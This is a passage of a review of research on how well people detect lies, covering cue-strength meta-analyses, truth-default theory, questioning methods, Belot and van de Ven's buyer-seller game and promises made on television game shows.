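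The estimate of 0.93 for G is less certain than the other two factors, because Hartwig and Bond could not calculate G from individual studies and instead divided 0.21 by 0.36 × 0.63. If receivers also pick up a little information that the coders missed, as people do in other judgment tasks, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so the main conclusion still holds, though only for averages. In the 25 groups of senders with both kinds of data, the agreement between cues to lying and cues to suspicion ranged from −0.68 to 0.97, and receivers were more accurate where the agreement was higher. In some settings, people may really be looking for the wrong things.

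### The dispute over cue strength

Behavioural cues to lying may be even weaker than published studies suggest. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) cite a median standardised difference (d) of 0.10 for 88 cues, meaning that liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96%. In *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke argued that the published figures are exaggerated. In a study comparing 20 liars with 20 honest people, a difference must reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will show large differences even for a useless cue.

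Luke simulated how publication bias affects the evidence on cues to lying. Brennen and Magnussen (2022) report in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* that, with only slight publication bias, the evidence looks just as it would if people could not spot lies from any cue. Cues also tend to look less useful the more often researchers have studied them. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, read Luke's simulations as leaving one exception, the amount of detail in a statement.

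If Luke is right, Hartwig and Bond's estimate of 0.36 for R_lie is probably too high. A lower value would strengthen their conclusion, but their formula allows only a small correction. With accuracy at 0.21 and R_judge at 0.63, R_lie cannot fall below 0.33, because G would then have to exceed 1. A larger correction would mean either that the accuracy figure is also inflated or that receivers respond to something coders have not measured.

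According to Brennen and Magnussen, some psychologists have given up on finding strong cues to lying in nonverbal behaviour, while others think future work may find them. Both groups agree that nobody has found any so far. Hartwig and Bond add that liars in most experiments have an easy task, since nobody questions them about details or can prove them wrong, so stronger cues might appear under pressure. This is a reason to run different experiments, but it doesn't give receivers a reason to watch faces now.

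Verbal cues work better but still lead to many errors. In the most widely used verbal method, criteria-based content analysis, trained assessors look for features of remembered experience, such as unexpected complications or admitted gaps in memory. According to Brennen and Magnussen, under an optimistic estimate of the method's power, an assessor who wanted to catch 95% of lies would also label 75% of true statements as lies. An assessor who allowed only 1% of true statements to be mislabelled would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

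### Receivers differ little, senders differ a lot

Weak cues also explain why outstanding lie detectors are hard to find. Bond and DePaulo's second meta-analysis (2008), on individual differences, covered 247 samples of people judging whether others were lying. After they removed the variation that chance alone would produce, the standard deviation in skill was less than one percentage point. The highest scores were no higher than chance would produce in a large group of equally skilled people. People differed more in how trusting they were than in how well they detected lies.

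Senders differed much more, as they did in Levine, Daiku and Masip's data. How honest a sender generally seemed affected judgments more than anything else Bond and DePaulo examined. Part of that impression has nothing to do with behaviour. In Hartwig and Bond's data, having a baby face correlated with suspicion at −0.37, the same as giving a detailed statement. A seller with an honest face therefore has an advantage that buyers cannot remove by being more attentive.

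Levine argues that accuracy is slightly above 50% because senders differ. A few people lie so transparently that almost everyone notices, and receivers can only guess about the rest. If one sender in ten were transparent and receivers guessed about the other nine, they would judge 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55% correctly. On this view, the 54% average comes from a mix of very easy and nearly impossible cases rather than from a faint signal in every lie.

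### Truth-default theory

This explanation is part of a broader theory, which Levine summarises on the web page *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*. According to the theory, people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and they believe others unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, it does not occur to them that a speaker might be lying. Levine first attributed truth bias to lazy thinking but now considers it useful, because communication depends on trust and most people are honest most of the time. The drawback is that the presumption of honesty "makes humans vulnerable to occasional deceit" (Levine, quoted in Medical Xpress, 2014).

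The hardest claim to test is that people are normally unsuspicious. Experimenters who ask whether a statement is a lie have already raised the possibility, so their participants are no longer in that normal state. Levine's theory allows for this by predicting that people will often lean towards belief even after they become suspicious. The psychologist Chris Street proposes instead that people without good evidence make an informed guess from what they know of the situation. Since most people are usually honest, they usually guess that a statement is true. Both accounts predict the truth bias seen in experiments, so researchers cannot use that finding to choose between them.

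Levine also reports that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own experiments. In Bond and DePaulo's data, however, receivers believed only 47% of statements by motivated senders in silent video. A theory of why people usually believe one another can accommodate such cases, but its proponents need to specify in advance what will trigger suspicion.

The theory's most important claim about accuracy is that people should stop relying on demeanour. Levine recommends what Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) calls an active strategy: considering motives, gathering evidence, and questioning the sender in ways that may lead to a confession. The most striking support comes from *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), in which an expert interviewed 33 people and judged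 all of them correctly. The 136 students who watched recordings averaged 79.1% accuracy, and their most common score was 100%. If there were equal numbers of liars and honest people, that average would correspond to a detection gap of 0.58, about seven times the usual one.

The expert's perfect score is unlikely to be luck, because someone with a true accuracy below about 90% would rarely get 33 out of 33. The students' score is more informative, because they had no special skill and asked no questions. They relied on answers that good questions had drawn out. But these results all depend on one interviewer, and Levine and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. It shows that high accuracy is possible, but not how many interviewers could achieve it or in what situations.

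### Questions that make liars give more away

A 2005 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues shows one way questions can work. Honest participants and mock thieves both touched a briefcase, and the thieves then took a wallet from it. When interviewers first revealed that they had found fingerprints on the briefcase, everyone gave an innocent explanation and receivers could not tell the groups apart. When interviewers kept the fingerprints back and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, many thieves denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence. A car buyer could do the same by reading the repair record before asking the seller whether the car has ever broken down.

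Brennen and Magnussen think the best current advice for practitioners is to let people give a free account, then introduce independent information late and gradually. This method cannot help a buyer who has no independent information.

Other researchers try to make lying harder, for instance by asking for a story in reverse order. They reason that liars already have a lot to keep track of, so they will struggle more than people who are simply remembering. One meta-analysis found about 70% accuracy with such methods, but Brennen and Magnussen report that critics who reanalysed the same data found a much smaller benefit, with the least reliable measurements giving the best results. Verschuere and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of 60%, which drops to 55% after correction for publication bias.

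### Teaching people the right cues

People who know more about the verbal cues to lying do not seem to be better at catching lies. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people how 17 verbal cues relate to lying, then had each person judge eight statements about unpleasant experiences. On average, participants were right about 5.5 of the cues. Those with more correct beliefs rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14). They were not significantly better at recognising truths when they had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", and were no better at catching lies. Overall, participants judged 59% of truths and 38% of lies correctly, an accuracy of about 49%. Results were similar for video, audio and transcripts.

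In a meta-analysis of 30 studies, Hauch and colleagues (2016) found that trained receivers were more accurate than untrained ones by a small to medium margin (a standardised difference of 0.33). Training helped people catch lies but not recognise truths, and it worked best when it covered the content of what senders said. The effect may be modest because receivers' intuitive use of cues leaves little to correct, as Hartwig and Bond's formula suggests.

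Some of the benefit may also come from effort. In a 2005 experiment by Levine and colleagues, training in made-up cues improved performance slightly, as did training in real ones. Not every made-up cue helps. *The Eyes Don't Have It* tested the popular claim that people look up to their right when they lie. The 21 participants who learned this rule scored 16.3 on a test where guessing would give 16, and the 29 who did not learn it scored 16.6.

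Brennen and Magnussen raise a further problem with training experiments. A person who learns that lies tend to be short can work out what counts as short by comparing a series of statements. Someone judging a single statement has nothing to compare it with, so the experiment may overstate how much training helps in practice. Brennen and Magnussen suggest analysing only each participant's first judgment.

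### Discussing the decision

Groups may detect lies better than individuals, even without training. In *Group discussion improves lie detection*, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley (2015) report four experiments in which groups who talked before deciding were more accurate than individuals, mainly because they caught more lies. Combining individual opinions did not produce the same gain, which suggests that people learned something from the discussion. *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* reviews the wider evidence and reports that groups, especially established ones, can outperform individuals, but that group size makes no significant difference.

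In a related task, *Thinking together* found that people recognised fake news better after a short group discussion than after extra time to think alone. This may not apply to judging whether a stranger is lying, because people discussing news can contribute facts that others lack, while a group watching a stranger may have little to share beyond impressions.

### Relying on a single cue

Unlike most training programmes, Verschuere and colleagues told people to ignore almost everything except how detailed an account was. In two of their nine studies, with 338 participants in total, people read short accounts of students' activities on campus. Half the students were telling the truth, and the other half were lying after taking part in a mock theft of an exam. Participants who rated honesty on a scale from −100 to 100 gave true accounts an average of 27 and lies 25. Those who rated only detail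 gave true accounts an average of 37 and lies 15.

When Verschuere and colleagues averaged the ratings of each account and applied a cutoff, they classified 65% to 67% of accounts correctly using ratings of detail, compared with 50% to 52% using ratings of honesty. These figures pool many people's ratings, so one person should expect lower accuracy. In a more realistic test, four interviewers questioned 44 people and believed those whose answers they scored at 6 or more out of 10 for detail. They correctly judged 91% of truths and 67% of lies, a detection gap of 0.58. That result is impressive, but it rests on 44 judgments, far fewer than the 500 or more that Levine, Daiku and Masip recommend.

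The advantage of using only one cue is smaller than it first seemed. In the last of the nine studies, participants who judged detail alone reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for those who judged detail and three other cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people and found 67% against 64.2%. They count this as a successful replication, but their data are only 1.23 times as likely if the methods differ as if they don't, which is very weak evidence of a difference. Participants who judged detail without a fixed cutoff did slightly worse than those who used four cues. All three groups were well above 54%, so directing people to the content of a statement seems to matter more than limiting them to one feature of it.

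Lob and colleagues tested the method on video. In their first experiment, participants who relied on detail judged 60.9% of statements correctly, compared with 52.6% for those who judged freely. The second experiment used two sets of recordings. Gaze was uninformative in one set and misleading in the other, where the honest people looked away most of the time and the liars did not. Participants who relied on detail judged 83.5% of statements correctly in the uninformative set but 59.5% in the misleading set, where those who judged freely did about as well. Lob and colleagues conclude that misleading behaviour can distract people even when they are told to ignore it. However, detail was also a weaker cue in the misleading set, where interviewers had rated the truths only two points more detailed than the lies, compared with four points in the uninformative set.

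Judging by detail works poorly when the lie is detailed. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, only 23% of observers told to look for detail recognised a deceptive interviewee, compared with 43% of those not given this instruction. A liar who knows the rule can add details on purpose, and Verschuere and colleagues expect more liars to do so when the stakes are high. They also limit their claim to accounts of past events by people who could give specifics if they were honest. A seller who only says "this is the one that suits you" gives almost no detail, whether honest or lying, so the best-supported cue in the literature is of little use.

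## Belot and van de Ven's buyer and seller game

Sellers in Belot and van de Ven's experiment made this kind of bare claim. Each had a few seconds to tell a buyer which of two products to choose, and everyone knew which product the seller profited from. Several objections to the psychologists' studies don't apply to this experiment, because nobody told the sellers to lie, both sides could win money, and buyers and sellers met face to face.

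### The rules

Belot and van de Ven ran the game in Amsterdam with 310 students, in 16 sessions of 18 or 20 people. Half were sellers and half were buyers throughout. Each seller drew a card from a deck of five red and five black cards and showed it only to the experimenter. A red card meant the red product suited the buyer, and a black card meant the black product did.

The seller then had 10 seconds to recommend a product, and the buyer privately wrote down a choice. Everyone knew the payoffs:

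| Seller's card | Buyer chooses red | Buyer chooses black |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Seller €20, buyer €20 | Seller €0, buyer €0 |
| Black | Seller €20, buyer €0 | Seller €0, buyer €20 |

The seller always wants the buyer to choose red, and the buyer always wants to match the card. Their interests coincide when the card is red and conflict when it is black. A shop assistant who earns commission on one brand is in a similar position, since that brand is sometimes the right one for the customer.

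Belot and van de Ven varied two features of the game. Everyone played ten rounds without questions and ten in which the buyer had another 90 seconds to ask the seller anything she liked. In some sessions the products were just card colours, and in others they were two holiday packages, which the seller knew from short descriptions and pictures. One package was clearly better, and the card determined whether it was the red or the black one.

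Sellers kept the same card for ten rounds, meeting a different buyer each time, and then drew again for the other ten. Buyers did not find out whether they had chosen correctly until the end, so they could not learn from their mistakes. The experimenters paid everyone for one of the 20 rounds, chosen at random. Each encounter was therefore worth at most €1 on average to each side, a much weaker incentive than the €20 shown in the table.

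### Why recommendations should carry no information

If everyone cares only about money and buyers cannot read cues, buyers learn nothing from a seller's recommendation in equilibrium. The proof covers three cases.

1. Buyers choose red more often after a red recommendation than after a black one. Every seller then earns more by recommending red, whatever the card. Since all sellers recommend red, the recommendation carries no information.
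2. Buyers choose red more often after a black recommendation. Every seller then recommends black, and again buyers learn nothing.
3. Buyers choose red equally often after either recommendation. Sellers then lose nothing by telling the truth. But suppose those with red cards recommended red even slightly more often than those with black cards. Buyers would do best to choose red after every red recommendation and black after every black one, which contradicts the assumption that they respond to both in the same way. A similar contradiction follows if sellers with red cards recommended red less often. Both kinds of seller must therefore recommend red equally often.

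In all three cases the buyer can only guess, and she earns €10 on average.

Many equilibria fit this description, including one in which every seller recommends black. Belot and van de Ven rule most of them out by assuming that at least a few buyers believe whatever they hear, or that at least a few sellers always tell the truth. All the other sellers will then recommend red, as long as buyers do not interpret recommendations backwards.

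Honest sellers also make a red recommendation slightly informative. Suppose that a share h of sellers always tell the truth and the rest always recommend red. Every seller with a red card recommends red, and so does a share 1 − h of those with black cards. If the two colours are equally common,

probability that a red recommendation is true = 1 / (1 + 1 − h) = 1 / (2 − h)

With h = 0.11, this is 52.9%. A buyer with no other information should therefore follow every red recommendation, so a small minority of honest sellers makes it easier for the other sellers to lie.

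### What sellers recommended

Sellers with red cards recommended red almost every time. Those with black cards told the truth about 11% of the time, and they earned more by lying. When they recommended red, buyers chose red half the time, which gave the seller an average of €10. When they recommended black, buyers chose red only 19% of the time, for an average of €3.80.

Few sellers were consistently honest. In 43 cases, a seller recommended black at least once during a set of ten rounds. The seller did so in all ten rounds in only 6 of those cases, and in one to three rounds in 24 of them. Most of the honest advice therefore came from people who held the same card and lied about it to other buyers. This does not fit a model in which some sellers always tell the truth and the rest never do so at their own expense.

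Buyers followed 56% of red recommendations and only 81% of black ones, even though a seller has no reason to recommend black falsely. Buyers who chose red after a black recommendation rated their confidence that the card was black at 4.4 out of 10 on average, so they seem to have suspected a double bluff.

### How well buyers detected lies

When sellers recommended red, buyers chose red 62% of the time if the card was red and 50% of the time if it was black. This detection gap of 0.12 is equivalent to 56% accuracy. Across all recommendations, the shares were 61% and 46%, a gap of 0.15. The larger gap includes the benefit of sellers' honesty, so 0.12 is the better measure of lie detection.

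| Version | D, all recommendations | Chose red when card was red* | Chose red when card was black* | D, red recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, no questions | 0.11 | 56% | 47% | 0.10 |
| Holidays, no questions | 0.18 | 63% | 49% | 0.14 |
| Cards, questions | 0.12 | 62% | 53% | 0.09 |
| Holidays, questions | 0.18 | 65% | 51% | 0.14 |

*After a red recommendation. Some gaps differ from the percentages by a point because of rounding.

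All eight gaps are significantly above zero. The experiment was large for this field, with 155 sellers and nearly 2,800 red recommendations, far more than the 20 senders and 500 judgments that Levine, Daiku and Masip suggest. With this many choices, chance could plausibly move the overall gap of 0.12 by about 0.04 in either direction. The result is therefore only weak evidence that these buyers did better than the receivers in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, whose gap was 0.08.

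The similarity is informative because psychologists have often blamed low accuracy on artificial features of their experiments. Here sellers chose whether to lie, buyers had a financial reason to detect lies, and both were in the same room, yet accuracy was still in the mid-fifties. But these changes could have had opposite effects on accuracy. Paying buyers may have raised it by making them more attentive, while letting sellers choose may have lowered it by removing some of the worst liars.

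Belot and van de Ven suggest another reason the lies may have been hard to detect. When the card was black, either the buyer or the seller got €20 and the other got nothing. Some sellers may have felt entitled to compete for the money and so shown little guilt. A financial adviser risking a client's savings might find it harder to feel that way.

The result shows that some information reached buyers, but the experimenters did not record the conversations, so nobody knows which cues buyers used. Buyers may have noticed a hesitation, a smile or the wording of the recommendation.

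### How much private information is worth

The payoffs make it possible to put a price on the seller's knowledge. Let T be the probability that the buyer chooses red when the card is red, and F the probability that she chooses red when it is black. If the two colours are equally likely,

buyer's average payoff = €20 × [T/2 + (1 − F)/2] = €10 + €10 × D

A buyer who knows nothing about the card earns €10 on average, and one who knows its colour earns €20. The seller's private information is therefore worth €10 to the buyer, and D is the share of this value that the buyer recovers. Across all recommendations D was 0.15, so buyers earned about €11.50. If every seller had recommended red and buyers had detected lies as well as they did among the actual red recommendations, D would have been 0.12 and buyers would have earned €11.20.

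Sellers who recommended red earned an average of €12.40 with a red card and €10 with a black one. Having the right product for the buyer thus raised their earnings by 24%, whereas the owner of a good car in Akerlof's market gains nothing from its quality. If sellers in this game could choose which product to stock, they would earn €2.40 more per customer with the suitable one, which gives them some reason to offer it unless it costs at least that much more to supply.

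Buyers could have recovered much of the same value without detecting any lies. Suppose a buyer follows every recommendation. She is right whenever the card is red and in the 11% of black-card cases in which the seller is honest:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 11% = 55.5%

A buyer who always follows the advice has a D of 0.11 and earns €11.10 without trying to judge anyone. Belot and van de Ven therefore also analysed red recommendations alone, for which this buyer has a D of 0.

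The actual buyers chose correctly about 57.5% of the time, only two percentage points more than if they had followed all the advice. This extra accuracy was worth about €0.40 to them and cost the sellers far more:

| What buyers do | Buyer earns | Seller earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess between red and black | €10.00 | €10.00 | €20.00 |
| Choose as they did in the experiment | €11.50 | €10.70 | €22.20 |
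| Follow every recommendation | €11.10 | €18.90 | €30.00 |

The totals differ because a successful lie only moves €20 from the buyer to the seller, while rejecting an honest red recommendation leaves both with nothing. The comparison depends on these payoffs and on sellers staying as honest as they were. In a market where a bad product can injure the buyer, believing a lie would do much more harm than it does in this game.

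These calculations assume equal numbers of red and black cards, but the draws varied by chance. Belot and van de Ven preferred D to the share of correct choices because a buyer who always chooses red cannot get a higher D from a lucky mix of cards. In their analysis of individual differences, 1,404 red recommendations came from sellers with red cards and 1,368 from sellers with black cards. A buyer who followed all of them would have been right only 51% of the time.

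### Whether questions and context helped

Belot and van de Ven had reason to expect that questions would help, because a liar has to invent answers and may contradict herself. Their first eight sessions, in 2012, seemed to confirm this. With questions, the detection gap was 0.18 for cards and 0.29 for holidays. In the abstract of their 2013 working paper, they called interrogation and contextual richness "important factors".

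In February 2014 Belot and van de Ven ran more sessions to try to replicate their results, and the large benefit of questions did not reappear. If the two sets of sessions count equally in the combined results, the gaps with questions must have been well below 0.10 in 2014. In the abstract of their 2014 working paper, they reported no evidence that either questions or context mattered. In the published article, they again reported no evidence that questions mattered, but found weak support for an effect of context.

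In the combined data, Belot and van de Ven estimate that questions lowered the detection gap by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to +7. They can therefore rule out an improvement as large as the one in the first sessions, but not a modest one. Buyers who could ask questions also spent 100 seconds with the seller instead of 10, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of questions from the effect of more time. The experimenters considered making both meetings equally long, but thought it would be awkward for two people to stand together with nothing to say.

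Being able to ask questions may have made buyers more trusting. When they could ask questions in the card version, they chose red after a red recommendation six percentage points more often, whether or not the recommendation was true. In the holiday version, the increase was about two points. The standard errors of the underlying percentages are three to five points, so chance could explain these increases. But the pattern matches Bond and DePaulo's finding that people who talk with a sender believe the sender more readily but are no more accurate.

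The questions may have helped so little because these buyers had no independent evidence to check the answers against, and there is almost nothing to ask about the colour of a card. A seller of holidays has more to say but doesn't need to invent it, because she can describe attractions that both packages share. Belot and van de Ven point out that extra detail can help a seller hide a lie as well as help a buyer detect one.

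The detection gap was about six percentage points larger for holidays than for cards, but the strength of the evidence depends on the method of analysis. In Belot and van de Ven's main model, which uses only red recommendations, the difference is not significant (p = 0.15). Other ways of handling variation between participants and sessions give p-values of 0.054 and 0.127. A simpler test that includes all recommendations gives 0.083.

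Belot and van de Ven also ran four sessions with 78 students in an economics class, but left them out of their main results because participation was compulsory and the students were more likely to know one another. Including these sessions reduces the gap for holidays to 0.11 without questions and 0.12 with them, compared with 0.07 and 0.11 for cards. The advantage of the richer holiday context therefore nearly disappears when buyers can ask questions. Advising buyers to get sellers to talk about the product in detail would require better evidence.

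### Confident buyers

After each encounter, buyers rated how confident they were that the card was red. Belot and van de Ven looked separately at the quarter of choices in which buyers were most confident of being right. After red recommendations, the gap for these choices was 0.19, equivalent to almost 60% accuracy, and sellers with a suitable product earned 37% more than those without one.

Buyers in the game could not use this confidence to decide whether to buy, because they had to choose one of the products. In a shop, an unsure buyer can walk away. If people buy only when they feel confident, sellers with good products may have an advantage larger than the overall gap in the game. But even the most confident buyers in the game were wrong about two times in five.

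Belot and van de Ven suggest that confident buyers may be more accurate because they are better at reading sellers and know it, or because they get sellers to reveal more, for example by asking good questions. The second explanation fits poorly with their own estimates. Among confident choices, the gap was no smaller without questions (0.19 for cards and 0.29 for holidays) than with them (0.16 and 0.19).

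They also found little sign that some buyers were more skilled than others. The correlation between buyers' success in the two parts of the experiment was only 0.018, and their scores were spread about as widely as luck alone would produce. This is a weak test, because each buyer heard only about nine red recommendations in each part. If buyers' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the expected correlation would be only about 0.03.

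A third explanation is that some sellers are easy to read, and buyers notice when they meet one. This would make confident choices more accurate even if all buyers were equally skilled. It also fits Levine's argument that a few transparent liars account for most successful lie detection.

### Convincing sellers

Sellers' success was more consistent. The number of buyers they persuaded to choose red in one part had a correlation of 0.235 with the number in the other, although they drew a new card in between. Each seller met only about ten buyers in each part, so luck must have weakened this correlation considerably. A rough calculation that allows for luck suggests that sellers' true persuasiveness had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, close to the 8 points that Levine, Daiku and Masip found for how believable people are.

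Sellers seem to differ more from one another when they lie. Among those with red cards, the number of successful sales varied about as much as chance would predict, but those with black cards included more very good and very bad performers than chance would produce. A buyer's risk may therefore depend more on which dishonest seller she meets than on how carefully she watches.

Neither gender nor how often people played poker was significantly related to success for buyers or sellers. People's ratings of their own ability to deceive or to spot deception did not predict success either.

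Some participants knew each other. Buyers believed honest friends and acquaintances 18 percentage points more often than they believed other honest sellers. They seemed to believe dishonest friends about 10 points more often too, though the difference was not statistically significant. Friendship may have increased trust more than it improved judgment. The evidence is weak, because the effect on honest sellers came from only one of the four versions of the game, the holidays without questions.

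Sellers who lied had a slight sense of whether the lie had worked. The more confident they were, the more likely the buyer was to have chosen red (a correlation of 0.13). For honest sellers, confidence and success were almost unrelated (0.02).

### Later experiments

*Lie against AI* moved the game to video conferences, partly to collect recordings for training a lie-detection algorithm. It reports that sellers lied and that buyers were not good at detecting the lies. The study is the closest follow-up to Belot and van de Ven's experiment, although people may communicate differently on video than in person.

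In *Experimental economics for machine learning*, Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues (2024) filmed people in a different lying experiment and trained an algorithm that detected lies with 67% accuracy. If that figure gives lies and truths equal weight, the detection gap is 0.34, almost three times the gap for Belot and van de Ven's buyers. Recordings may therefore contain cues that people fail to use. But the two experiments had different lies and senders, so we cannot tell from them how much an algorithm would have helped these buyers.

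*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) found even weaker detection in a different task. In the study, 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos, one about a real news story and one about an invented story. The students could earn $10 if a receiver believed them. The 193 receivers each watched 20 videos and could earn $5 for judging a randomly selected one correctly. They believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones, a gap of 4 percentage points, which is a third of the gap in Belot and van de Ven's game.

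Gneezy and Serra-Garcia cite Belot and van de Ven's study among earlier ones in which receivers were not much better than chance. Belot and van de Ven conclude that detection partly removes the seller's advantage. Both descriptions fit a gap of 0.12, because a buyer who relies on her judgment will often be wrong, but the difference can matter to sellers over many sales.

Senders in the news experiment predicted, on average, that receivers would believe 67% of their true videos, which was 11 percentage points too high. Their average prediction for false videos was 51%, almost exactly right. They had some sense of which true videos receivers would believe, but no sense of which false ones they would. Belot and van de Ven's sellers showed the opposite pattern, so it remains unclear whether liars can tell when they have been convincing.

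Some people may stay honest because they overestimate how persuasive the truth is. In another experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let senders choose between recording a true video and a false one. When a lie that was believed paid twice as much as a truth that was believed, 33% chose to lie. When lying paid twice as much whether or not anyone believed it, 81% chose to lie. Many senders in the first case apparently told the truth because they thought it would be more persuasive.

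A belief that the truth is persuasive cannot explain why some sellers honestly recommended black in Belot and van de Ven's game, because sellers earned nothing when the buyer chose black. Dislike of lying is a more likely reason. In ordinary commerce, where sellers profit from many kinds of sale, overestimating how persuasive the truth is could keep some sellers honest when lying would earn them more.

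Knowing a sender's incentives can help far more than watching the sender's behaviour. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which receivers detected lies almost perfectly when they knew about an incentive that predicted whether senders would lie. Belot and van de Ven's buyers also knew the incentives, but these were the same for every seller. A red recommendation always paid, and only the hidden card determined whether it was a lie. Similarly, knowing that a salesperson earns commission is a reason to be cautious about all her recommendations, but it does not reveal which ones are false.

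Buyers in the game also knew from the start that sellers might lie to them. Belot and van de Ven acknowledge that people may be more credulous in everyday life.

Sellers' honesty may also depend on what they have to hide. In this game it was a fact about the world, the colour of a randomly assigned card. Belot and van de Ven cite a 2013 study by Marta Serra-Garcia and colleagues, who found that people are less likely to lie about their own actions than about such facts. The 11% honesty rate may therefore underestimate honesty when the private information is what a person has done or has decided to do.

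## Predicting whether people will keep a promise

The sellers in Belot and van de Ven's game hid a fact. People can also hide what they plan to do, by making a promise they do not intend to keep. Someone who promises to repay a loan and means it is not lying, even if she later changes her mind. Researchers can usually observe only whether people keep a promise, not whether they meant it when they made it. In most experiments people act within minutes of speaking, so most broken promises are probably lies.

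Economists study such promises with games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

A promise to cooperate is cheap talk. Every player gains if the other cooperates, so a player who plans to defect has as much reason to make the promise as one who plans to keep it.

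### Share or grab on Dutch television

*Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) used a Dutch game show that ended in a variant of this game. Two finalists talked briefly, then each chose to share or grab a prize (median value €1,683). If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. Across 69 episodes, 43% of the 138 finalists shared.

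The 169 observers, mostly students, typically watched four or six episodes each. They stated the probability that each finalist would share, once before the finalists talked to each other and once afterwards. More accurate predictions earned them more money. They made 1,672 predictions at each stage and never learned what the finalists had chosen.

After the talk, observers put the probability of sharing 7 percentage points higher for finalists who went on to share than for those who grabbed. If an observer trusted each finalist with the probability she had assigned to that finalist, her detection gap would be 0.07, close to the 0.08 in Bond and DePaulo's data. The gap may be smaller, because the 7 points come from a regression that adjusts for how trusting each observer was, while the unadjusted averages imply a difference of about 3 points. When Belot and colleagues converted the probabilities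 into yes-or-no predictions, 52% were correct, whereas predicting "grab" every time would have been correct 57% of the time.

On average, observers estimated that 43% of all finalists would cooperate, which was the true figure. But their predictions for the particular finalists they watched averaged 52%. Seeing someone apparently made observers more trusting.

Observers also used some of the right cues. Women were 19 points more likely to share than men, and observers raised their estimates for women by 8 points. They correctly ignored age and attractiveness but overlooked that finalists who had contributed more of the prize were less likely to share it. Watching a full 25-minute episode instead of a six-minute version made no difference to their predictions.

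### Volunteered and prompted promises

Nearly half the finalists explicitly promised to share. Some volunteered the promise, and others made it only after the host asked what they intended. All but one of the finalists the host asked said they would share.

| What the finalist said | Finalists | Shared | Average estimate for sharers, before and after talk | Average estimate for grabbers, before and after talk |
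|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 74 | 28% | 53%, 51% | 52%, 50% |
| Volunteered promise | 45 | 73% | 56%, 56% | 55%, 53% |
| Prompted promise | 19 | 26% | 43%, 53% | 56%, 52% |

(The article prints the numbers 45 and 19 the other way round, but only this order fits the overall sharing rate of 43%.)

A promise was a strong sign that a finalist would share if she volunteered it, but a promise made in answer to a question had no predictive value by itself. This is probably because a dishonest player who is asked directly has little choice but to say yes. If no one asks, she can avoid promising by talking about her plans for the money or saying that sharing is good in general.

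Observers gave far too little weight to volunteered promises. Their estimates of sharing were about 5 points higher for finalists who volunteered a promise than for those who made no promise, but the actual difference was about 45 points. This underreaction to a strong cue contrasts with Hartwig and Bond's finding that people overreact to weak cues.

Observers could not tell which volunteered promises were false. They seemed to do better with prompted promises, raising their estimates by 10 points for finalists who would share and lowering them by 4 for those who would grab. Belot and colleagues call this the Columbo effect, after the television detective who surprises suspects with one last question. They suggest that surprise makes a lie harder to disguise, or that people who volunteer false promises are better liars.

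The evidence for this effect is thin. It depends on 35 predictions about the only five finalists (26% of 19) whose prompted promises were true. Observers had also rated these five unusually low before hearing them speak. Throughout the experiment, observers tended to raise low estimates and lower high ones when they estimated again. Belot and colleagues report that the effect remains when they allow for the first estimate. Even so, observers' final estimates were 53% for honest finalists and 52% for dishonest ones, a difference too small to be much help in deciding whom to trust. In Belot and van de Ven's later experiment, buyers' questions brought no clear benefit either.

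### Promises that leave a way out

A player who plans to defect but dislikes lying can choose words that are not strictly false. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, tested this idea with *Golden Balls*, a British show whose finalists chose to "split" or "steal". They call a statement malleable if the speaker can later reinterpret it as true. "I came here to split" is malleable because the speaker may have changed her mind since arriving. "I will split if you split" is also malleable because she can later say she expected the other player to steal.

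*Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (Turmunkh, 2017) contains an earlier version of the study, with 564 contestants, who played for more than $20,000 on average. Many of them used more than one kind of statement.

| Kind of statement | Example | Contestants who used it | Of these, chose to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, unconditional | "I will split" | 37% | 66% |
| Implicit, unconditional | "I want to split" | 56% | 58% |
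| Explicit, conditional | "I will split if you split" | 7% | 59% |
| Implicit, conditional | "I want us to split" | 32% | 48% |

Only 32% of contestants who used none of these split the money. After allowing for a contestant's other statements, background and prize, Turmunkh estimates that a plain "I will split" raised the probability of splitting by 22 percentage points. An implicit but unconditional statement raised it by 12 points, and conditional statements made no detectable difference. Repeating the same kind of statement had no further effect.

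The ranking broadly fits the idea that defectors prefer deniable statements, with one exception. Contestants who appealed to their character, for example by saying stealing was not in their nature, were 24 percentage points more likely to split, though the estimate is imprecise because only 27 contestants did this. These statements only imply a promise to split, but they predicted splitting as well as a plain promise did. Perhaps vouching for one's character on television makes stealing more embarrassing, even if the words are deniable. Saying "You can trust me" did not predict whether a contestant would split.

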